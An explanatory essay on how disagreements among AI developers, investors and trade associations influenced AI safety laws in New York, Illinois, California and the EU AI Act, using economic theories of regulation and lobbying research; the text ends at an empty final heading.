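# How Divisions Among AI Companies Shape AI Safety Laws

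## What does it mean for an industry split to decide a law?

AI safety laws put duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. Depending on the law, a company may have to publish how it guards against catastrophes, report accidents to the government, pay an outsider to check its work, or keep a dangerous model off the market. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since 2024, and Congress and the Massachusetts legislature are considering more. AI companies lobby on nearly all of these bills, and they often want different things.

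Outside audits provide the clearest contrast. New York's legislators dropped a yearly audit requirement from the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. Less than seven months later, Illinois enacted one in SB 315. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while several trade associations, which lobby for many member companies, opposed it.

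An industry split is any public or documented disagreement among AI and technology firms, investors or trade associations over the same bill or provision. Splits are common, but saying that one decided a law means claiming that the outcome would have been different without it, which is much harder to establish. The audit requirement may have survived because two of the biggest developers broke with the rest of the industry, but New York and Illinois differ in many other ways, and legislators have their own reasons for their decisions.

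### Who the parties are

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable and costly models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets the threshold at a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their leading models on servers they control and sell access through products such as ChatGPT and Claude and through interfaces that other companies' software can call.

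Other developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They give these models away and earn money in other ways: Meta from advertising, IBM from software and consulting, and the French company Mistral from paid models and services. When Meta and IBM founded the AI Alliance in 2023 to promote open development, ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* noted that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI had not joined. The division isn't complete, though, since Meta and those five companies all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, according to its *Membership* page.

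Both kinds of developer need computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent it out, Nvidia designs the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, so anyone who counts the companies on each side of a bill can count the same money twice.

Venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz buy shares in young companies. The start-ups they fund mostly sell products built on other companies' models, and the strictest duties in the state laws usually don't apply to them. The Illinois audit requirement, for instance, covers only developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Still, *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026), by the Center for American Entrepreneurship, a start-up lobby group, complained that nobody yet had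 the means to carry out such audits credibly.

Copyright holders are the only group here that does not build AI. Authors, publishers, record labels and film studios sell their works and licenses to use them, and AI companies have trained on many of those works without paying. Copyright holders take part in safety debates because they want the law to make developers disclose what they trained their models on.

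That leaves the trade associations, which sell representation to their members. A company and its own association can end up opposed. TechNet, a network of technology executives, has welcomed both Anthropic and OpenAI as members. Both companies supported the Illinois bill, yet in May 2026 TechNet's representative told a state committee that the audit would force private actors into "highly subjective determinations," according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The disagreement did not extend to every issue. In August, TechNet welcomed a court ruling in Anthropic's suit against the US Department of War. NetChoice, another association that fought the audit, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's appeal in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit by authors.

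An association's position is poor evidence of any one member's. Cleland (2026), in a court declaration for NetChoice, names Amazon, Google and Meta among its members, but NetChoice (2026) closed its testimony against SB 315 with a note that its views do not necessarily represent those of its members. The Chamber of Progress, a center-left tech coalition, makes a stronger disclaimer. Its *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* states that the group's corporate partners have neither a vote nor a veto over its positions. Google may have asked for a NetChoice letter against audits or may never have read it, so the letter shows only that Google belongs to a group that opposed audits, not that Google opposed them itself.

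### Where a provision can die

Most bills change a great deal before any public vote. In American legislatures, they first risk losing clauses in committee, where a sponsor may cut one to gain a colleague's support or quiet an opponent. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the RAISE Act lost its whistleblower protections this way. It lost its audit requirement the same way. The official history at the top of the amended bill records two rounds of changes in committee, but not the reasons for them or who asked for them.

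On the floor, members usually vote on the bill as a whole. A floor amendment can remove a single provision, and all of them fail if the bill is voted down, but a sponsor who fears either outcome has a strong incentive to remove a disputed provision beforehand.

After a bill passes the legislature, it goes to the governor. A veto ends the whole bill, as it did for California's SB 1047 in 2024. Illinois governors can also issue an amendatory veto, which returns a bill with specific changes for the legislature to accept or override. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a letter on NetChoice's behalf, Bos (2026) asked Governor JB Pritzker for a full veto or, failing that, an amendatory veto striking only Section 10(d), the audit provision. Pritzker instead signed the bill on July 6, 2026.

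New York's governors have even more flexibility, because they can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later rewrite it. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it, which left months for bargaining. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul first proposed replacing the text almost word for word with SB 53, the weaker law that California had just enacted. Legislative leaders objected and won back some provisions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents instead of the 15 days Hochul had offered, but not a ban on releasing unsafe models. Hochul signed the June text on the understanding that it would be rewritten, and the legislature did so in 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals the article that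 both chambers had passed and replaces it with a new one. A deal like this can remove a provision that has majority support in both chambers without a separate vote on it.

The European Union also negotiates laws in private. After the European Commission proposes a law, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each settle on a position. Negotiators from the three institutions then work out a single text in meetings called trilogues, and the Parliament and the Council must both approve it. Because a compromise needs the support of enough governments, a company that persuades a few large ones can threaten a provision that the Parliament strongly supports.

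A state provision that survives all this can still be preempted, meaning that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025, a US House committee approved language that would have stopped states from enforcing any AI law for ten years. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition* (2025) describes the protest from state attorneys general of both parties, and the Senate removed the language that July. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that President Trump renewed the effort by executive order in December, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

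Each of these stages gives the losers of the previous one another chance. The Chamber of Progress lobbied against SB 1047 in legislative hearings, continued while legislators amended it, and then asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. A defeat in committee is therefore weak evidence of who will win in the end.

### When a split is decisive

A split is decisive when the outcome for a provision would probably have been different had the dissenting firms sided with the rest. For the Illinois audit, the question is whether Section 10(d) would still have become law if OpenAI and Anthropic had joined TechNet and NetChoice in asking for its removal. Dissenters can save a provision that the rest of the industry opposes or defeat one that the rest would have tolerated.

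Two weaker kinds of influence can look from outside like an industry split deciding a law. In one, a company changes the wording of a provision in exchange for its support, but some form of the provision would have passed anyway. WTTW News reports that Illinois legislators amended SB 315 in May 2026 after recommendations and requests from Anthropic, a state agency, the advocacy group Secure AI and Senate Republicans. The changes clarified who may perform an audit and moved the effective deadline from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic clearly influenced the text, but that alone does not show that the audit requirement depended on its support.

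A change in wording can make it unclear whether a provision passed or died. Illinois requires a compliance audit, in which an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the published account of how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks. An independent evaluation would test how dangerous the model is, regardless of what is in the framework. If a company agreed to support a bill only after its sponsor replaced an independent evaluation with a compliance audit, it would be more accurate to say that the original provision died.

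The other weaker role is to give political cover to legislators who already want a provision. A developer's endorsement helps them answer the charge that they are wrecking an industry, but they would have gone ahead without it, less comfortably. Vote counts do not settle whether this happened. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously and the Senate nearly so, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The wide margin could mean that the sponsors had votes to spare and the endorsements were only cover, or it may have been that wide because the two companies had removed the usual reason to vote no. The sponsors' earlier actions are better evidence, especially whether they had committed to the audit before any company endorsed it.

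A split may also have had nothing to do with the result. Dunne (2026) reads the California, New York and Illinois laws as "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set," with Illinois contributing the audit. If that is right, the audit owes more to a plan among states than to how the companies divided. A governor's ambitions, public opinion or the merits of a proposal can also determine the result.

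### What the evidence can show

Testing whether a split was decisive requires knowing who asked for what, clause by clause. "Supported SB 315" is too coarse. The NetChoice letter is more useful because its fallback request singles out the audit. CCIA (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, also asked for a veto but proposed an alternative approach like those of Virginia and Connecticut. Letters and testimony also show when a group held a position. In Illinois, anyone can file a witness slip, a public form for registering a view on a bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Senate AI and Social Media Hearing Details*). None of these documents shows that a legislator took those views into account.

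The next question is what changed in the text and when, and successive versions of a bill are the best evidence. As introduced in March, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, set the maximum penalty for a first violation of its safety duties at 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models. For a company that had spent $1 billion, that was $50 million. The Senate's amended version, which passed in June, capped the penalty at $10 million, and the 2026 rewrite capped it at $1 million. For that company, more than four-fifths of the reduction came before Hochul's negotiations began. Commentators can get this kind of sequence wrong. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says New York passed an audit requirement and then removed it, but the June text already had none.

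The nearest thing to an experiment is to compare what happened to the same provision in places where companies lined up differently. Audits offer several comparisons. A Michigan bill that Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes also included them, and in May 2026 the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor tried again with the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which would require yearly outside verification. But the provisions are rarely identical, and something else has usually changed in the meantime. New York's original audit duty could have begun 90 days after the bill became law, while Illinois gave developers about a year and a half, so a shortage of auditors is a much stronger argument against New York's original duty than against Illinois's.

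Lobbying records are of limited help. US federal reports list a client's quarterly spending and the bills its lobbyists worked on, but they need not state which side the client took or which clause it objected to. Bill numbers can also mislead. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* records that the bill was introduced in the Illinois Senate in January 2025 as a set of technical changes to a law on predatory loans, so anyone who lobbied on it that winter was not lobbying about AI.

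The largest gap is private meetings, where a company can make threats, bargain, or quietly drop an objection that it maintains in public. Accounts of these meetings are incomplete. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (December 11, 2025) relied on one person familiar with the talks, who listed a requirement to report security incidents among the provisions removed from the RAISE Act. But City & State later reported that Hochul had proposed a 15-day reporting rule, and the deal reached eight days after the Axios story included a 72-hour rule. Axios' source may have seen a different draft or spoken imprecisely. Neither account shows which companies had asked the governor for what.

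## Why do AI companies want different laws?

AI companies can agree about the dangers of AI and still disagree about a safety law, because the same clause can cost one developer almost nothing and force another to discontinue its main product. Companies also have motives beyond direct costs, such as their reputation with staff and customers or their leaders' beliefs about the risk. A company usually has several of these motives at once, and its public letters rarely show which one mattered most.

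### What each company has at stake

The simplest reason is that the same law costs some companies more than others, depending on what they already do. If a law requires developers to publish a safety framework and employ people to test their models, a developer that already does both can comply for little more than the cost of legal advice, while a competitor without a safety team has to build one.

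Lawsuits are hard to budget for because a single catastrophe could produce claims larger than the company itself. Some developers might therefore accept new duties in return for legal protection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes such a trade. The government would authorize and oversee private bodies that certify developers who volunteer for scrutiny. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This protection would be most valuable to companies with many users and enough money to attract lawsuits.

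Some companies could not comply with certain rules no matter how much they spent. Developers of open-weight models often cannot monitor how people use them. They also cannot guarantee that safeguards stay in place because, as Ball points out, anyone who has the weights can remove them, frequently with very little computing power. A law requiring developers to maintain safeguards would add to OpenAI's expenses, but it would come close to banning other companies from giving their weights away.

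Size thresholds, like the one in the Illinois audit, exempt many companies. Exempt companies may still object, because start-ups and their investors hope to grow past the threshold. Ball adds that a threshold based on the model itself, such as the computing power used to train it, covers more companies over time as more of them build models that would once have been at the frontier.

A company that fears stricter rules later may support a mild law in the hope of preventing a harsher one, or oppose the mild law because legislators might add to it. The Illinois law gives the second worry some support, since it is much like California's apart from its audit.

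Reputation matters because developers sell to cautious customers, such as banks and hospitals, and compete for researchers, some of whom worry deeply about catastrophic risk. A company's position also depends on who speaks for it. In a book reviewed by Wilson (2001), the political scientist Cathie Jo Martin drew on hundreds of interviews with corporate government-relations executives. She found that the best predictor of a company's openness to proposals such as national health insurance was whether it employed enough policy specialists to follow the debate. But Wilson cautions that these specialists may be more liberal than the executives they work for. A policy team's support for a bill therefore does not guarantee that the company will fight for it.

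Martin's work also suggests why a trade association can oppose a bill more strongly than its largest members do. Small businesses have more influence than large ones in broad associations such as the US Chamber of Commerce, and an association that compromises risks losing members to a competitor that is less willing to. TechNet may have faced similar pressure over the Illinois audit.

Finally, some executives may believe that AI is dangerous. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, worried that other developers would not match OpenAI's safety standards and argued for imposing such standards by law. It also notes that OpenAI was commercializing its products rapidly at the time. Competition can lead developers to skimp on safety research, so a company that sincerely wants to be careful has a reason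 to want its rivals bound by the same rules, as does a company that only wants to raise its rivals' costs.

### Why companies sometimes ask for regulation

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek regulation themselves and that it mainly serves their interests. A government can do things for an industry that no company can do alone, above all keep out new competitors. For instance, when Stigler wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Stigler's idea is now called regulatory capture, although he never used the phrase in the article (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*).

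In one of Stigler's cases, two industries were on opposite sides. American railroads faced new competition from trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Still, the railroads did not always get their way. Stigler found that weight limits were looser in states where farmers had many trucks, where trains mostly made long hauls that trucks could not compete for, and where the roads were better.

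Politics also tends to favor small firms. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest American refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8 percent. The exemptions for small developers in today's AI laws fit this pattern.

Stigler's thesis is too sweeping, as an essay in ProMarket argues, and the economist Sam Peltzman later offered a milder version. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman accepts that a safety rule can benefit the public on balance and still weaken competition. The high cost of proving that a new drug is safe and effective falls hardest on small innovators, and many smaller banks left the business after the US financial reforms of 2010. Harm to small firms is therefore not enough to show that large firms wrote a rule for that purpose.

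To explain why an industry splits, a theory has to allow for rules that burden some firms more than others. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed how a dominant firm can profit from such a rule even if its own costs go up. Suppose a mandatory product standard makes production more expensive for smaller competitors. They cut their output, and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if, at its original level of output, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost does. It can gain without driving anyone out of business or losing money first, as it would in a price war.

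Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), used a similar idea to explain why some American companies lobby for climate rules. In the simplest version of the model, two firms sell the same product, and a rule adds an amount *a* to firm A's cost per unit and *b* to firm B's. After both firms adjust their output, A's profit is (*m* + *b* − 2*a*)² / 9, where *m* stands for the size of the market, so A gains only if *b* is more than twice *a*. If *m* is 100 and the rule adds 1 to A's unit cost and 3 to B's, A's profit rises from about 1,111 to 1,133. If the rule adds only 1.5 to B's, A's profit falls to about 1,100.

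Companies are less likely to support a rule that doesn't apply to some of their competitors. If the market includes one unregulated importer, company A gains only if the rule costs company B more than three times what it costs A. An exempt start-up selling a comparable product would have the same effect.

Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed a renewable energy standard that the state's voters approved in 2004. It then found that the standard was much harder on competitors with older gas plants, and by 2007 it was campaigning for a stricter one. The aluminum producer Alcoa, which had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power, supported a national bill in 2009 to cap carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. Its competitor Noranda, whose smelter relied on electricity from coal, threatened to move to Mexico if the bill became law.

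Kennard also tested the theory on publicly traded US companies, identifying 8,216, but missing data reduced the two main analyses to 2,722 and 531 companies. Companies were more likely to lobby for the 2009 bill if many of their competitors were in places that depended on coal or had coal reserves. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure was associated with an increase in the likelihood of around 70 percent of the base rate. Kennard stresses that these are correlations, and they cannot show what motivated any particular company.

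The model also shows how lobbying records can make an industry look united when its members have different interests. If lobbying has a fixed cost, a company that would benefit from a rule may stay silent when the officeholder strongly opposes it, while the rule's opponents keep lobbying.

Companies with a commercial interest in a rule often have allies who support it for moral reasons. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle described reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s and meeting industry representatives who feared that the reviewers would get rid of costly rules. He compared such companies to bootleggers, who support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they can sell alcohol illegally while legal sellers are shut. Baptists support the same laws on moral grounds and supply the respectable argument for them. In AI policy, safety advocates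 resemble the Baptists, but a developer can have both motives, and its commercial interest in a rule does not prove that the safety argument for the rule is wrong.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a rule requires AI developers to have outsiders test their models. Firm A already does most of this and would spend $2 million a year to comply, while Firm B would spend $20 million. B raises its prices to cover the expense and loses $15 million of business, 30 percent of which ($4.5 million) goes to A. After compliance costs, A gains $2.5 million, not counting the cost of serving the new customers. A therefore supports the rule, and B opposes it.

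That gain is fairly fragile, because A would lose money on the rule if serving the new customers cost more than about 56 percent of the extra revenue.

Now suppose legislators exempt B because it is small. B keeps its prices and its customers, while A still pays $2 million but gets nothing in return. A no longer has a commercial reason to support the rule, so if it still supports the rule, it must have some other motive. Relatedly, Kennard proves that making a rule cheaper for the weaker firm can lead to a weaker rule, because the stronger firm has less reason to lobby for it.

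Firm C gives away an open-weight model and earns $60 million a year from services built around it. Legislators add a clause requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy of their models. A and B can comply at almost no cost because their models run only on servers they control. C cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded, so it would have to withdraw the model and lose the $60 million a year. If A captured 30 percent of that business, the clause would be worth $18 million a year to A, less than a third of C's loss. C therefore has much more reason to fight the clause than A has to support it, and a longer deadline would only postpone C's loss. B might also gain some of C's customers, and it would then oppose the rule as a whole but want to keep the shutdown clause.

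### Do the largest companies want safety rules to keep out competitors?

Critics often accuse the largest AI companies of supporting regulation because it would burden smaller competitors more. Writing a safety framework costs roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so it is a heavier burden for a small company. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek noted that the chief executives of both Google and OpenAI had called for more regulation, and that OpenAI researchers had suggested restricting the use of large amounts of computing power. They argued that, whatever the intention, established companies would find it easier to comply with such measures. The Brookings Institution, which published their work, receives funding from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, though it says that donations did not influence the findings.

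The accusation is more plausible for federal licensing than for the state laws. In May 2023, Altman asked a US Senate committee for a federal agency that would license the most capable models, and a license is close to the airline certificates that Stigler wrote about. The state laws have exemptions, and as the worked example shows, a company gains nothing from compliance costs that its competitors don't have to bear. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless supported the Illinois bill. New entrants at the frontier also face much larger obstacles than an audit. Vipra and Korinek themselves emphasize the cost of training a model and the scarcity of computing power, data and talent.

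The usual reply to the accusation that large developers want regulation to keep out new ones is that most large developers opposed the strictest bills. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, for example. Vipra and Korinek report that Google and Microsoft lobbied in Brussels to put the duties on companies that build products with general-purpose models instead of on the models' developers. This was in their interest, but it would also have spared new model developers, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to keep them out.

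Still, a company that opposes a strict bill may be seeking an advantage. Under the theory, a company supports only rules that cost its rivals much more than they cost the company itself. It would oppose an expensive rule that hit everyone equally, so Google's opposition to SB 1047 is consistent with both explanations. The accusation is more credible when the company likely to be hurt is a large rival that no exemption protects. Restrictions on releasing open weights are the clearest case, because they could hurt Meta badly but barely affect a company that never releases its weights.

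### When does business lose?

Political scientists have found little evidence that a united industry always wins. In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), Smith examined US lawmaking since the Second World War and found that business tends to lose when it unites behind a position, unless the public agrees with it. According to Wilson, Smith explains that united business usually faces well-organized opposition from labor unions or public interest groups, which mobilize public opinion. Business does better on the many technical issues that nobody else contests.

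This does not mean that unity causes defeat, because companies tend to unite over issues that voters watch closely, such as taxes and air pollution. Wilson admired the book but thought it relied too heavily on some of its statistics, given how hard it is to measure public opinion or decide whether a policy favors business.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) studied 98 US federal issues chosen at random, which avoided the common bias of picking famous fights. It reports that 60 percent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and that differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. Existing policy had a large advantage, so a few dissenting AI companies that want to stop a new duty start from a stronger position than a few that want to create one.

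*Assessing business advantage in Washington lobbying* (2015), a later article by Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues on the same 98 issues, compared how business fared against different types of opponents. According to Penn State's *Businesses don't always get what they want*, business was about as likely to succeed as the citizen groups opposing it, and over a shorter period it succeeded only about a quarter of the time.

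*Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) examined the positions of more than a thousand interest groups and other non-state actors on EU legislation. It found that business was less successful overall than citizen groups, but could protect its interests when there was little conflict among interest groups or when the European Parliament had a limited role.

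These studies measure success, which is not quite the same as influence, and they mainly compare business with other interests, not with rival companies in the same industry. Still, the EU result suggests that a split could matter most for technical provisions that few people outside the industry would otherwise notice, such as audit clauses and reporting deadlines. If business usually gets its way on these provisions, a large developer can make them contested by openly disagreeing with its competitors.

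### Two environmental precedents

The best-known example of a split that helped a rule pass is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. The American company DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. It opposed new limits for years, but in 1986 it supported an international one. European producers such as Britain's ICI and several of their governments remained more reluctant. The treaty required industrialized countries to halve their CFC use before the end of the century.

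DuPont had several of the motives that AI companies have now. Environmentalists were pressing the US government for domestic limits, which would have restricted DuPont but not its European competitors. DuPont was also well placed to develop substitutes and sell them at higher prices. But researchers had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and American diplomats were already pushing for deep cuts. DuPont's support made the treaty easier to reach, but it may not have been decisive. The commercial parallel with AI is also limited. A developer that supports audits has no replacement product to sell, although one that supports restrictions on open weights does, because customers who lose access to an open model may pay for a closed one.

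The 2009 climate bill shows that a split among companies is not always enough to pass a law. BP, Duke Energy and Caterpillar belonged to a coalition whose draft legislation, Kennard reports, was the direct model for the bill. The bill passed the House of Representatives in June 2009, then stalled in the Senate the next year after opposition surged among Republican voters.

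## How did two European start-ups change the AI Act?

DuPont and Alcoa openly broke with their competitors. The fight over foundation models in the EU's AI Act is harder to classify. Like Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the two start-ups at its center, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, wanted fewer duties for companies that build large models. But the start-ups also had the backing of national governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to remove binding rules for these models from the law, and for a few days the whole Act seemed likely to fail.

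### How foundation models entered the Act

The European Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, regulated AI according to its use. A company selling software to the police, for instance, would have to assess and reduce the software's risks, while companies selling AI for most other uses would have few duties or none. The proposal had no rules for foundation models, which have many uses and were then little known outside the field.

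Governments take turns chairing the Council for six months each, and *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) describes how successive chairs changed the text. In 2021, Slovenia added an article confirming that general-purpose AI would fall outside the Act until somebody sold or used it for a regulated purpose. In 2022, France proposed duties for general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. The Czech government then proposed that such systems meet every requirement for high-risk AI. France's proposal came about eighteen months before it led the opposition to regulating this technology.

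OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Parliament adopted its own position in June 2023. Article 28b of that position put duties on the developers of every foundation model, whatever people later used the model for. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have to examine their training data for bias, test their models throughout development, and register them in an EU database.

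The case for regulating the models themselves was that some harm happens before anyone builds a product. According to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*, more than 50 experts and institutions signed a report by the AI Now Institute, a US research organization, that made this point. Its example was developers violating people's privacy to collect training data. A rule about how a hospital or a bank uses the finished model would not prevent that. A flaw in one model can also spread to every product that other companies build on it, and those companies may be unable to find the flaw.

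### The tiered plan and its collapse

On October 24, 2023, negotiators from the three EU institutions moved toward a compromise. The Parliament gave up its plan to impose the same duties on every foundation model, and the strictest rules would apply only to the most powerful models, which were mostly American. Spain, then chairing the Council, circulated a draft on November 5 that would require all developers to document what their models could and could not do and show that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess their systemic risks (risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole) and undergo audits. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) reports that the plan included red-teaming (having testers try to defeat a model's safeguards) before release and an external review afterward.

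The negotiators had not settled which models counted as the most powerful. The Council wanted the Commission to decide within 18 months of the law taking effect, while the Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself.

The plan lasted less than a week. Kohn and van Neerven date the revolt to November 9, when, in a technical committee of the Council, France, Germany and Italy opposed any regulation of foundation models. On Friday, November 10, the Parliament's representatives walked out of a meeting, reportedly two hours early, because there was nothing left to discuss. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member Axel Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he would have put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%" when he left the room. By the following Wednesday, he thought they were about even.

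The three governments set out their alternative, which they called "mandatory self-regulation," in a joint paper on November 18. An unnamed parliament official called it "a declaration of war." Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that the governments wanted a code of conduct in place of rules in the Act. Developers would publish a data sheet for each model with technical information, its intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would write guidelines. The EU could introduce penalties only after repeated breaches of the code and, according to Euractiv (2023), an assessment of what had gone wrong.

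The paper mainly argued that the risks come from how people apply AI, not from the technology itself. The critic in Verfassungsblog replied that a code with no outside checks or penalties would amount to a statement of good intentions, and that the costs of compliance would fall on the thousands of small businesses and public agencies that adapt the models. The second point is serious because a small company can test its own product but usually cannot find out what went into somebody else's model.

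On November 19, the Commission offered a compromise that kept two tiers but, according to TIME, added only a non-binding code of conduct for the most powerful models. This compromise became the basis for further talks. The final round began on December 6 and, after about 36 hours of bargaining, produced an agreement considerably stricter than the Commission's compromise.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act |
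|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models | All foundation models, through a code of conduct | All general-purpose AI models, with a stricter tier for those posing systemic risk |
| Main duties | Reduce foreseeable risks, check training data, test, document, register | Publish data sheets | Everyone documents; the top tier also tests its models, reduces systemic risks, reports incidents and secures its models |
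| Outside checks | Independent experts, as one suggested method | None in the law | The EU's AI Office can demand information and evaluate models, but the Act requires no routine audit |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### What the final rules require

The final text uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead of "foundation model." Developers of these models must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to the companies that build on their models, although open-source developers are exempt from some of these requirements. All developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

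The stricter tier is for models with systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

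The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating that number is to multiply six by the model's parameters and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. With 15 trillion tokens, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, while one with 400 billion parameters would need about 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as how many users it has.

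Computing power is a crude measure of danger, since a newer model can be more capable than an older one that took more computation to train. But developers can estimate the computation needed before training, so they know which rules will apply.

The threshold mattered a great deal politically. In early 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that only OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded it, which would mean that neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha had a model in the top tier. By May 2026, more than 30 models exceeded the threshold, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor citing the research group Epoch AI. The threshold in Illinois's law is ten times higher than the AI Act's.

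### How the start-ups reached their governments

Mistral started in April 2023. Just over two months later, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department. Representatives of Mistral and Dust, another French AI start-up, also dined with President Emmanuel Macron at the Élysée Palace. Stanislas Polu, Dust's founder, wrote afterward that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" announce a policy based on it the next.

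Mistral's best-connected advocate was Cédric O, Macron's minister for digital affairs until 2022, who became a shareholder in the company and one of its advisers. In June 2023, O helped organize an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the Parliament's text would put Europe's competitiveness at risk. In October, he said that the Act could "kill" Mistral. O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat alongside representatives of Meta and Google on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI.

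As a minister, O had taken a different view. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes O telling a New York conference in 2022 that "we need more regulation," even if that meant different rules in Europe and America. The group notes that France's ethics authority had barred O from lobbying former government colleagues, and cites reports that O's shares in Mistral earned €23 million. Changing position after ChatGPT would not have been unusual, but O had a large financial reason to do so.

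Aleph Alpha had similar access in Germany. Between June and November 2023, it met 12 times with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the economy minister, Robert Habeck. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet retreat in August. The company also supplied a system to the state of Baden-Württemberg, and the federal digital minister hoped to use it in the national administration. When Aleph Alpha announced $500 million in funding that autumn, Habeck appeared at the press conference.

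The start-ups' first main argument was that heavy rules would hurt small developers most. Habeck adopted it, warning that very large companies could comply with the Act while a company like Aleph Alpha might struggle. The start-ups' second main argument was that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Andrulis said in October that "we don't need to regulate foundational technology at all," and Mensch told TIME that regulating applications was the only enforceable approach and the only way to prevent "US regulatory capture" in Europe.

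The argument about small developers was a good objection to the Parliament's June text, which treated a company with 22 employees like Google, but a much weaker one to Spain's plan, whose strictest duties would fall mainly on American companies. On Kennard's model of lobbying, Mistral might even have been expected to support a plan that burdened its rivals so much more. It probably had two reasons not to: it hoped to build frontier models of its own, and in early November nobody knew where the threshold would be. If the Commission could set the threshold after the law had passed, it could choose one low enough to cover Mistral.

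### Did the start-ups tip the scales?

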